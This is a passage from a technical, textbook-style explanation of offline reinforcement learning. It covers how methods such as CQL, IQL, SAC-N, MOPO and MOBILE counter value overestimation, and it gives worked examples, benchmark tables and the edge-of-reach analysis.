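
If the critics assign a candidate action values of 4 and 8, its combined value is 5. In the one-state example, G would propose only the recorded action, so the target would be 0.99 times that action's own value, and the estimate would fall to 0.

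BCQ imitates the data when it has one candidate action and cannot adjust it, but becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. When Fujimoto's team raised Φ, the limit on adjustments, on the expert dataset, returns fell and value estimates became less stable.

BCQ matched or beat the agent that recorded the data on all three Hopper datasets, although plain imitation did best on the expert's dataset. In a fourth test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, and BCQ did much better than this demonstrator. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a tabular version never does worse than the policy that collected the data in environments without randomness, but the version with neural networks has no such guarantee. With slightly different settings, its value estimates sometimes became unstable on the half-cheetah after 750,000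 training steps, possibly because its generative model had begun to produce unfamiliar actions.

### Lowering the value of unseen actions

BCQ leaves the critic's errors in place and limits which of them the policy can reach. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the critic's training instead. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

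loss = α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − y)²

The first term lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the dataset. The two effects cancel where the policy matches the behaviour in the data. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

The version of CQL in most of their experiments does not wait for the policy to find an overrated action. It replaces the average over the policy's actions with a smooth maximum over all actions:

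penalty = α · [ log( sum over a of exp Q(s, a) ) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

In the one-state example with α = 1, estimates of 0.99 for the recorded action and 1 for the untried one give a penalty of 0.70. Training reduces the penalty mainly by lowering the untried action's value, because no recorded reward counteracts that change. Once the estimates reach 0 and −3, the penalty is 0.05 and the policy picks the recorded action.

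Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the critic's value for a policy, averaged over the policy's actions, is at most the policy's true value. The critic may still overestimate the value of an individual action. The proof covers tabular critics, linear critics and some idealized neural networks. Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

The table shows the difference between each critic's predicted value and the return its policy actually earned, as a check on whether the bound holds in practice. The critics were trained on a dataset from a half-trained Hopper policy. A good Hopper policy earns about 3 per step, so its true discounted value is around 300.

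| Method | Predicted value minus true value |
|---|---|
| Minimum of 2 critics | 26 trillion |
| Minimum of 4 critics | 438 million |
| Minimum of 10 critics | 1.1 trillion |
| Minimum of 20 critics | 885,000 |
| BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data | 4.3 |
| CQL without the term that raises recorded actions | −157 |
| CQL | −7.5 |

Errors in the trillions are consistent with the multiplicative growth in the one-state example and are far larger than a single maximum over noisy estimates could produce. Taking the minimum of two critics, as TD3 does, did not contain them. CQL slightly underestimated the return, and the underestimate was twenty times larger without the term that raises the values of recorded actions.

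### Scores on D4RL

The dataset in this comparison, hopper-medium, belongs to D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020 and that became the standard test. Its normalized score places a policy between a random one and an expert:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score can exceed 100 if the learned policy beats the reference expert. For each simulated robot, D4RL offers several datasets, including "random" data from a random policy, "medium" data from a partly trained policy, "expert" data from a fully trained policy, and mixtures of two sources. The table shows some of the four-seed averages that Kumar and colleagues reported. The column for earlier methods gives the best score among BEAR and two versions of BRAC, all of which keep the policy close to the data.

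| Dataset | SAC, no offline defence | Imitation | Best of three earlier offline methods | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| hopper-expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| hopper-random-expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| halfcheetah-random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 28.1 | 35.4 |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
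| pen-cloned | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

SAC learns almost nothing from most of these datasets, even those recorded from an expert. It does far better on halfcheetah-random, probably because random behaviour leaves fewer actions untried. CQL's advantage is largest on mixed data, where imitation copies the bad behaviour along with the good, while on expert data imitation does as well as any other method.

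A critic can help in the maze task even when no recording contains the whole route. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to the goal, bootstrapping can join them, because the value of B learned from the second run enters the target for the first. CQL was the only method to score above 0 on the maze, and its score of 15.8 was still low. On pen-cloned, where a robot hand has to turn a pen, imitation beat every method that used a critic.

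### Never asking about unseen actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which removes the maximum over actions from the training target. Training a critic only on recorded next actions avoids errors from misjudging unseen ones, but the critic then learns the value of the recorded behaviour, and the aim is to improve on that behaviour. IQL therefore estimates the value of the best recorded actions, using three losses.

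The first trains a second network, V(s), on the critic's estimates for recorded actions. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), its loss is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. An error with V too low has weight τ, and an error with V too high has weight 1 − τ. Suppose that a state has two recorded actions, equally common, with values 0 and 10. The loss is smallest at V = 10τ. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, 5. At τ = 0.7, the setting in the sample code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), V is 7, and at τ = 0.99 it is 9.9, close to the maximum.

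The second loss trains the critic towards r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error, which averages over outcomes and so keeps V from overrating an action because of one lucky outcome. The third loss trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))). At β = 0.5, the action worth 10 gets about 150 times the weight of the action worth 0. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that β moves the policy between copying the recorded behaviour and always taking the best-rated action.

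In the one-state example, V can only equal the recorded action's value, so the target is 0.99 times that value and the estimate falls to 0. The critic still has an estimate for the untried action, but training never uses it.

IQL's performance depends on its settings. A high τ brings V close to a maximum over noisy estimates, and such a maximum causes overestimation bias. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ lowered IQL's total return by 16.2%. Four other changes, such as leaving the rewards unnormalized or using a different learning rate for the policy, each lowered it by between 14% and 17%.

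### The minimum of many critics

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) argues that CQL and the methods that stay close to the data discourage every unfamiliar action, including those whose value a critic could estimate well by generalizing. Its method, SAC-N, returns to TD3's minimum over critics but uses N critics instead of two.

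If the critics' estimates for an action are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum of N estimates is approximately

m − σ · Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Taking the minimum is thus like subtracting a multiple of the critics' disagreement. The multiple is about 1.5 for ten critics and 3.0 for 500. Recorded actions lose little, because the critics agree on them. In An's measurements with ten critics, the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded ones, and the gap widened as N grew.

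SAC-N beat CQL by a large margin on the medium datasets for half-cheetah and Hopper, but it needed 500 critics on Hopper. Kumar and colleagues had used at most 20 critics, and the minimum of their estimates still exceeded the true value by 885,000, so their result does not contradict An's.

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to how the estimates change around a recorded action. Suppose two critics both value this action at 5, and a small step in some direction raises both estimates to 6. The minimum is then 6, and the policy moves there. If the step instead raises one estimate to 6 and lowers the other to 4, the minimum falls to 4. In hopper-medium, the critics' slopes were often nearly parallel, and performance was worst when they were nearly parallel.

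Their second method, EDAC, trains the critics to have different slopes. It adds a term to the loss that shrinks the length of the average slope:

‖ (1/N) · sum over j of ∇ₐ Qⱼ(s, a) ‖²

When each slope is scaled to length 1, this measure is 1 if all the slopes are identical and 0 if they cancel out. EDAC needs about a tenth as many networks as SAC-N and, when it was published, had the best results on most of the D4RL datasets in its paper's comparison. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes SAC-N's large ensemble as its drawback.

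The protection depends on the critics disagreeing where they are wrong. In the one-state example, ten critics with independent guesses centred on 0 would all overrate the untried action about one time in a thousand. If their guesses are alike, the minimum of ten is little better than one guess. Fujimoto and colleagues had already tested ensembles of four and ten critics on the Hopper expert's data, training the policy to choose only actions on which the critics agreed. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. Methods that learn a world model from a fixed dataset use disagreement similarly, subtracting it from the predicted reward.

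### What pessimism costs

An overly cautious critic rarely gives a disastrous action a high value, but it may also undervalue good ones. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe CQL as prone to excessive pessimism and very sensitive to its penalty weight α. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured this sensitivity on a task where a robot arm moves two cubes. The share of unfamiliar actions was lowest at α = 2, but the success rate peaked at α = 10. At higher α, success fell and the policy moved no closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty lowers values everywhere, until the critic can barely distinguish good actions from bad ones.

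Kim and Oh reduce bootstrapping by using more of the recorded rewards. An ordinary target uses one recorded reward and then the critic's estimate. They average targets that use one, two, three or more recorded rewards before the critic's estimate, and a higher λ gives more weight to the longer ones. The critic then learns the value of a mixed policy that behaves like the data with probability λ and like the new policy otherwise. In the one-state example with the ratio of 1.1, the growth factor per update drops from 1.089 at λ = 0 to 1.078 at λ = 0.5 and to just under 1 at λ = 0.9, where the values no longer grow without limit. But a fixed wrong guess of 1 would still raise the recorded action's value to 0.91, and Kim and Oh also keep CQL's penalty. They report better D4RL results than methods with one-step targets, and little sensitivity to α.

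The cost of pessimism becomes most visible when an agent goes on to learn online, which is a common reason for training it offline first. In the one-state example, nothing in CQL's loss sets a floor for the untried action's value. If that action is in fact excellent, the agent will be slow to try it, and when it does, it needs many updates to undo the earlier training. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a floor. In the penalty, it replaces the value of each of the policy's actions with

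max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) )

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. Once an action's estimate is below V_ref(s), the penalty stops lowering it. If the recorded behaviour is worth 5 and the critic rates an unseen action at 9, Cal-QL can lower the 9 to 5, whereas CQL could take it to −50.

Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, argue that the floor solves only half the problem, because both methods still prefer every recorded action to every unrecorded one. That is bad advice if the dataset consists mostly of failures. RankQ replaces the penalty with a set of comparisons. For an action a from a successful attempt, it trains the critic towards

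Q(a) > Q(a + noise) > Q(a + twice the noise) > Q(random action)

For an action from a failed attempt, the method requires only that the critic rank it above a random action. The critic's estimates then increase towards successful actions from every direction, so a policy that follows the slope ends up near them. The ordering assumes that an action closer to a successful one is better. Choi and Xu acknowledge that this may be false for individual actions and rely on the ordinary Bellman loss to correct such cases.

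RankQ was tested on vision-language-action models, the robot policies that were also trained inside video models. Each model made 200 attempts at a simulated task, trained on those recordings, and then continued training with only eight new attempts per update. On two of the three tasks, about 80% of the recorded attempts were failures. RankQ's average success rate was 38.2 percentage points above that of the next best method. With more data, the gap was 13.7 points. On a real robot, the success rate for cube stacking rose from 43.1% with the original model to 88.9% with RankQ, but that comparison does not include Cal-QL. On D4RL's mazes and hand tasks, with three seeds each, only CQL, Cal-QL and RankQ had some success in every environment. RankQ's clearest gains were in the large mazes, and elsewhere it was roughly level with the strongest alternatives.

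### A critic that only ranks

Lin and colleagues question whether the policy should learn from the critic at all. With no new data to correct the critic, a policy that follows it can drift further from the recorded behaviour. In one of their diagnostics, 6.8% of an imitation policy's actions fell outside the region that covers 95% of imitated behaviour. For policies trained against a critic, the share was 16.8% with one common method and 31.3% with another.

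One method therefore trains the policy and the critic separately. The policy learns to imitate the recorded behaviour and then stays fixed, while the critic learns from the same data. To act, the agent samples N actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The critic's estimates may be far too high, as long as they rank the actions correctly. In the one-state example, the policy would propose only the recorded action, so the critic's estimate for the other action would not affect the choice.

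The table gives average success rates on six groups of goal-reaching tasks, with every critic trained on a fixed dataset. In the joint training column, the policy learned from an IQL critic in the usual way.

| Tasks | Imitation alone | IQL, joint training | IQL critic ranks proposals | Plain Q-learning critic ranks proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 25% | 31% | 34% | 41% |
| HumanoidMaze | 7% | 19% | 50% | 33% |
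| AntSoccer | 15% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| Two cubes | 6% | 67% | 79% | 61% |
| Scene | 31% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| Puzzle | 1% | 28% | 84% | 87% |
| Average | 14% | 48% | 69% | 62% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that even a plain Q-learning critic, with none of the defences described above, is good enough for ranking. The table supports a weaker claim, that ranking reduces the need for a cautious critic but the choice of critic still matters. The plain critic beat jointly trained IQL in four of the six groups. But when both critics were used only to rank proposals, IQL's did better in four of the six, and the plain critic never succeeded on three of the five HumanoidMaze tasks.

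Ranking proposals is still a form of search, and ranking too many can lower success. On the task with two cubes, choosing the IQL critic's top-ranked proposal succeeded 5% of the time with one proposal, 69% with two, 77% with four and 62% with 32. More proposals include more unfamiliar actions, and the critic rates some of these too highly. Picking one of the 32 at random succeeded only 7% of the time, so the gains came from the critic's ranking.

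The number of proposals now serves the same purpose as α in CQL, and it is much easier to adjust because changing it requires no retraining. Finding the best number still takes trials in the environment, which a fixed dataset cannot provide. Lin and colleagues also note that the critic can choose only among actions that the imitation policy proposes, so the agent will seldom or never find good behaviour that is missing from the data or very rare in it.

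## Uncertainty penalties in offline planning

A critic trained on a fixed dataset has little evidence about actions missing from it, so most of the defences in the previous section keep the policy close to the data. A world model trained on the same dataset can predict where an untried action would lead. If the prediction is right, the agent can find behaviour better than any in the dataset, but it has no new data to correct a wrong prediction.

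In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran MBPO, an ordinary model-based method that uses short rollouts from real states, on 12 D4RL datasets with no further data collection. MBPO beat SAC, which has no world model, on 11 of them, but it scored only 4.9 on hopper-medium, where imitation scores 29.0. Lowering the reward wherever the model's predictions were uncertain raised MBPO's average score on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was a Hopper dataset that came partly from an expert, where plain imitation beat both versions by a wide margin.

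### The shared procedure

Most offline methods with a world model adapt MBPO. They still start short rollouts from recorded states and train a policy and a critic, usually with SAC, on both recorded and imagined transitions. But they train the ensemble only once, on the fixed dataset. MOPO trains seven networks, as MBPO does, and generates rollouts with the five most accurate. These methods also estimate the uncertainty of each imagined transition and make uncertain ones less attractive. They differ mainly in how they treat the uncertainty.

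### Subtracting the uncertainty from the score

The 100 plans from the first section show what a penalty can do. The ninety familiar plans were each worth 1 and had scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the ten unfamiliar plans were each worth 0 and had scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2. An unfamiliar plan scored highest in about 95% of draws.

If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from every score, a familiar plan loses 0.2, so the best familiar score falls from about 1.25 to 1.05. An unfamiliar plan loses 4, so it needs an error above 5.05 to win. Each of the ten unfamiliar plans has about a 0.6% chance of that, and the chance that at least one does is about 6%. The average true worth of the winning plan rises from 0.05 to 0.94.

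This requires accurate standard deviations. In the next table, the planner still subtracts two estimated standard deviations, but every estimate is too small by the same factor.

| Estimated deviation, as a share of the real one | Chance that an unfamiliar plan wins | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.55 |
| 25% | 77% | 0.23 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.10 |
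| No penalty | 95% | 0.05 |

A uniform error like this is easy to fix. If every estimated deviation is half the real value, the planner can subtract four deviations instead of two. Errors that affect only some plans are harder to fix. Suppose the networks agree about one of the ten unfamiliar plans, so its estimated deviation is 0.1, the same as for a familiar plan. The unfamiliar plan then beats the best familiar one in 27% of draws. Raising the penalty coefficient doesn't help, because it lowers both scores equally.

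### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

MOPO uses the spread that each network outputs along with its prediction. The policy trains on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · max over networks i of ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

where r̂ is the predicted reward, ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖ is the overall size of the spread that network i predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the predicted reward is 3, the largest spread is 1.1 and λ is 1, the policy receives 1.9.

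Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's return in the penalized model is at most its real return, provided the estimate of the model's error is never too low. They acknowledge that their practical estimate isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. A single network's spread is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and taking the largest spread across several networks makes an underestimate less likely.

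MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, compares the networks' average predictions μᵢ instead:

disagreement(s, a) = max over pairs i, j of ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖

In MOReL, when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the rollout enters a terminal state with a strongly negative reward. Suppose the half-cheetah must pass through three doubtful steps, each with a penalty of 2, to reach a gallop that earns 20. Under MOPO the sequence is worth 14, so the policy can learn it. Under MOReL, the first doubtful step may end the rollout. Yu and colleagues prefer the gradual penalty for this reason. The threshold is safer if the gallop exists only in the model, because no predicted reward beyond the threshold can offset the uncertainty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, with a gradual penalty inside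 a trusted region and a cut-off outside it.

Both measures count every disagreement about the next state, including those that make no difference to the return. MOBILE, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, counts only disagreements that change the critic's training target. Each network predicts next states for the same action, and the critic values them, which gives one Bellman target per network. The penalized target is

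y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − β · (standard deviation of the networks' targets)

Two networks might predict positions for the half-cheetah that are a metre apart on a flat track. If the critic values both positions at 50, there is no penalty. Two other predictions might differ by only a few degrees of tilt, but with the robot about to fall in one of them. If the critic values that state at 10 and the other at 50, the standard deviation that sets the penalty is about 20.

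The penalty now depends on the critic, so it disappears if the critic overrates both states equally. MOBILE also estimates the targets by random sampling, and *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that penalties based on such noisy estimates cause problems in training.

Two other methods need no uncertainty estimate. RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2022, is a game between the policy and the model. The policy trains to raise its value in the model, and the model trains to minimize

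λ · (value of the policy in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

The second term keeps the model consistent with the recorded data. Where there are no data, little opposes the first term, and the predictions move towards outcomes that are bad for the policy. If λ is too large, the model also distorts transitions that the data support.

COMBO, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, extends CQL's penalty to imagined data. It lowers the critic's values for imagined states and actions and raises them for recorded ones. Where the imagined steps closely resemble the recordings, the two effects largely cancel.

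### Scores on hopper-medium

Sun and colleagues compared these methods when they introduced MOBILE. The table gives the D4RL scores for hopper-medium.

| Method | What makes doubtful behaviour less attractive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Largest predicted spread, subtracted from the reward | 62.8 |
| RAMBO | A model trained to lower the policy's value | 87.0 |
| COMBO | Lower critic values for imagined data | 97.2 |
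| MOBILE | Disagreement between Bellman targets | 106.6 |

The ranking is less informative than it looks. Yu and colleagues reported 28.0 for MOPO on an older version of the dataset, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. MOPO's score also depends heavily on its settings. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) reimplemented MOPO and got 17.3 on the older hopper-medium data. Searching over the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks raised the score to 69.3. The best settings had a λ of about 37 and rollouts of 42 steps, whereas the original experiments used 1 or 5 for each.

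Over 12 datasets, the search raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2, about the same as the published averages for MOReL and COMBO. Much of the gap between MOPO and its successors may therefore come from tuning. The search tested candidates in the true environment, which is not possible in a real offline problem. With one configuration for all tasks and λ adjusted automatically, the average was 49.0.

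Higher scores also don't show that the penalties work by preventing model exploitation, and experiments that replace the learned dynamics with the true ones suggest another explanation.

### Comparing the estimates with the real error

Lu and colleagues also checked whether the penalties are large where the model is wrong. In one test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on datasets collected with other policies. In the other, they looked at policies that exploit the model.

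1. They trained policies in the models without any penalty.
2. They compared each policy's predicted return with its real return and kept the five policies that the models overestimated most.
3. They ran these policies in the models and recorded each penalty at every step.
4. They loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo to find the correct next state, and so the size of the model's error.

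The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the steps in the same order as the squared error.

| Uncertainty measure | Half-cheetah, other datasets | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's largest predicted spread | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
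| MOReL's largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last measure combines the networks' predicted spreads with the differences between their predicted averages. All three measures are informative, but on the half-cheetah they are clearly less informative at the states that exploiting policies visit, where a penalty matters most. Two other, more complicated measures had almost no correlation with the error on the half-cheetah.

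The errors came in spikes rather than simply building up along a rollout, and the rollout often returned to realistic states afterward. This helps explain why long rollouts with a heavy penalty did well. In Hopper and half-cheetah rollouts combined, the ensemble's standard deviation detected the largest 10% of errors with an AUROC of 0.90, but the steps farthest from the dataset with an AUROC of only 0.79. Some steps far from the data got a small penalty because the networks agreed there, and their predictions were often accurate. A penalty on disagreement can therefore let a policy leave the data where CQL would hold it back.

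### Walking robots trained from recordings

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied the approach to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. To their knowledge, nobody had done this successfully before.

The world model, RWM-U, is a recurrent network that predicts the robot's speeds, joint angles and joint torques from its recent history. The network ends in five heads that each make a prediction, and the penalty is λ times the spread between their predictions. Policies train with PPO on 100-step rollouts (two seconds of motion), much longer than those in MOPO's original experiments.

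Li and colleagues tried three penalty weights on the hardware.

- **λ = 0.2.** The policy earned high rewards in the model, but the robots had unstable gaits and frequent collisions.
- **λ = 1.0.** The robots walked stably.
- **λ = 2.0.** The robots stood still or made small, ineffective movements.

Choosing the penalty weight by imagined reward alone would have led to a weak penalty, just as choosing the temperature by score in the Doom simulator would have led to the lowest one. Finding a good weight required tests outside the model.

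They also varied the mixture of simulated and real recordings and scored each policy on the real ANYmal D.

| Training data or comparison policy | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
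| Policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

A moderate amount of real data helped, but a large amount hurt. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the real recordings, which contain few risky moments or failures. The best policy clearly beat the policy that had collected its data, but its lead over the policy trained online was no larger than the spread of its own results. A conventional simulator supplied 80% of the best policy's data.

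### The right order and the wrong size

Li and colleagues report that the disagreement between the heads closely follows the prediction error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this on the released model with ten 20-second recordings of a simulated ANYmal D. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so disagreement ranked the errors well, but it greatly underestimated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one estimated standard deviation of the prediction, compared with about 68% for a calibrated estimate.

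Singh found three causes. The heads disagree too little even on a single step. They share most of the network, so they can differ only in how they turn the same internal state into a prediction. The program also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, so their differences never build up over a rollout. When each head continued from its own predictions, 33% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation.

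The spread that each head predicts for itself, the quantity MOPO uses, would have been useless. The released code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and trains on its squared error. For a prediction μ with spread σ and a true outcome y, the expected loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

This is lowest at σ = 0 whatever the data, so training shrinks the spread towards zero.

A larger λ can make up for a disagreement that is too small by a constant factor, as in the example of the 100 plans, but the factor changes along the rollout. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), the disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 to cover 68% of outcomes one step ahead, and by 31 over 100 steps. A λ that suits the first step therefore makes the penalty almost five times too weak over the full rollout. These figures come from ordinary walking, possibly from the model's own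 training data, and a policy that exploits the model may reach states where the uncertainty estimate is worse.

The audit also trained policies in rebuilt simulators and tested them in a MuJoCo model of the robot that Singh built by hand. Three simulators were single networks, so they had no disagreement penalty. They predicted returns of 3.8 to 5.1, against 2.1 for the released model, but the policies trained in them fell in every test episode. The recordings contain no falls, and the simulators almost never predicted one.

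A penalty did not reliably solve the problem. In a rebuilt simulator with five heads, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a simulator trained on six million transitions, the policy avoided further penalties by ending episodes early. The average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to one because the penalty for each step exceeded its reward. For example, if each step has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, a hundred steps total −50 and one step totals −0.5. MOReL's terminal state prevents this because its reward is worse than that of continuing.

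Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in how he trained the simulator, and he did not test on a physical robot. He also found that more accurate prediction did not guarantee a policy that could walk. He fine-tuned the released model on data from his MuJoCo robot and tested 18 versions. All 18 predicted the robot's behavior better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

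### Good plans that the data do not cover

Even a perfectly calibrated penalty lowers the scores of good unfamiliar plans along with bad ones. Suppose one of the ten unfamiliar plans has a true value of 3, three times that of a familiar plan. It outscores the best familiar plan in 81% of draws without a penalty, but in 15% after the planner subtracts two standard deviations.

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes the two extremes of the penalty weight. At zero, the planner treats the learned model as accurate. At infinity, the reward no longer matters and the planner stays as close to the data as it can, which amounts to imitation if the data come from an expert. Li's robots that stood still at λ = 2.0 were probably close to the second extreme.

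Yu and colleagues tested whether MOPO's penalty still allows new behaviour. They took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping while running. The best recorded episode earned 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO averaged 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO, which has no penalty, and 1,070 for the best method without a world model. In a second task, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the policy had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO's gain over the best recorded episode was much smaller there (2,531 against 2,312), but MBPO failed almost completely, scoring 14.

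The half-cheetah's jump was new, but the recordings covered enough of the robot's physics for the model to predict it. A penalty discourages a good plan most when the data also lack the physics the plan depends on. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) therefore question whether offline agents need to be pessimistic. Their agent trains on many world models that are plausible given the data, and it aims for the best average return across them. Its policy has a memory, so after deployment it can work out from experience which model fits and adjust its behaviour. In a simple choice problem without states, this approach did especially well on low-quality datasets, where staying close to the recordings means repeating poor behaviour.

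## Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones

MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all penalize imagined steps where the world model is uncertain, because their designers attributed the failures of offline planning to model errors. If they were right, a model without errors should need no penalty and should give the best results. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) tested this on the simulated robots of D4RL.

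### A test with a perfect model

The experiment replaces only the learned dynamics in the usual offline procedure, in which a policy and its critics train on short rollouts from recorded states, with the simulator's true dynamics. This removes model uncertainty, so MOPO's predicted spread, MOReL's disagreement and MOBILE's spread of Bellman targets are all zero. The three methods become identical, and one set of runs tests all of them.

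The table gives D4RL scores averaged over six seeds. The medium-replay datasets contain all the data an agent recorded while training up to the medium level.

| Dataset | Learned dynamics, MOBILE's penalty | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 74.6 ± 1.2 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 72.2 ± 4.1 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 ± 2.5 | 84.9 ± 17.6 |
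| hopper medium | 106.6 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 11.1 |
| hopper medium-replay | 103.9 ± 1.0 | 71.5 ± 32.2 |
| hopper medium-expert | 112.6 ± 0.2 | 6.1 ± 6.8 |
| walker2d medium | 87.7 ± 1.1 | 7.2 ± 1.6 |
| walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 ± 1.5 | 7.9 ± 1.9 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 ± 0.7 | 7.7 ± 2.1 |

On five of the nine datasets, the policy scored below 20 with the perfect model and above 87 with the learned one, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0.

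The half-cheetah's score hardly fell on two of its three datasets. The paper's table is slightly inconsistent, because it gives the same score and spread for both datasets but also reports a 7% drop for the medium one, which would mean a score of about 69. Performance was far from collapsing with either figure.

The half-cheetah runs serve as a control because they used the same program, with the same kind of short rollouts and no penalty. A mistake in connecting the simulator to the program would probably have ruined them too. They also show that short rollouts without a penalty do not always cause failure, so some further condition must be present on Hopper and Walker2d and largely absent on the half-cheetah. The paper does not identify this condition. One difference is that Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, while half-cheetah episodes always run to full length. Rollout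 length may be another. In the settings that Sims and colleagues list for their own method, rollouts last five steps on the half-cheetah but one step on most Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

MOPO can fail even when the dynamics are not exactly the true ones. On walker2d medium-expert, the researchers also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200.

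### States at the edge of reach

The explanation that Sims and colleagues propose starts from the length of the rollouts, which designers keep short because model errors build up over long ones. Suppose the dataset contains only state A, every rollout lasts two steps, and the robot can move from A to B, from B to C and from C to D:

A (recorded) → B → C, where the rollout stops. D comes after C, but no rollout gets there.

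Each imagined step trains the critic's value for the state where the step begins, using its value for the state where the step ends.

| Imagined step | Value that the update trains | Value that the update uses in its target |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A | B |
| B → C | B | C |
| C → D | None, because no rollout takes this step | None |

The value of C is therefore part of a target but never changes in response to a reward. The trouble develops as follows.

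1. The agent can try any action in A and B, so the critic learns what those actions lead to.
2. The agent reaches C only when the rollout is over, so it never acts there.
3. The critic's estimate for C depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and it may be much too high.
4. Updates copy the error to B, and then from B to A.
5. The policy learns to head for C because C looks valuable. More rollouts now end in C, but none of them corrects its value.

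Sims and colleagues call C an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but none can reach it earlier. If the dataset also contained B, a rollout could start there, reach C after one step and act in it. C would then get a trained value, and D would be the edge-of-reach state instead. Rollouts that last a whole episode have no edge-of-reach states.

If every reward is 0 and the critic values C at 10, the update raises B to 9.9 and A to about 9.8. So far the error is bounded, but a neural network's estimates for similar states move together, so the values of B and C can grow without limit, as the two values did in the one-state example.

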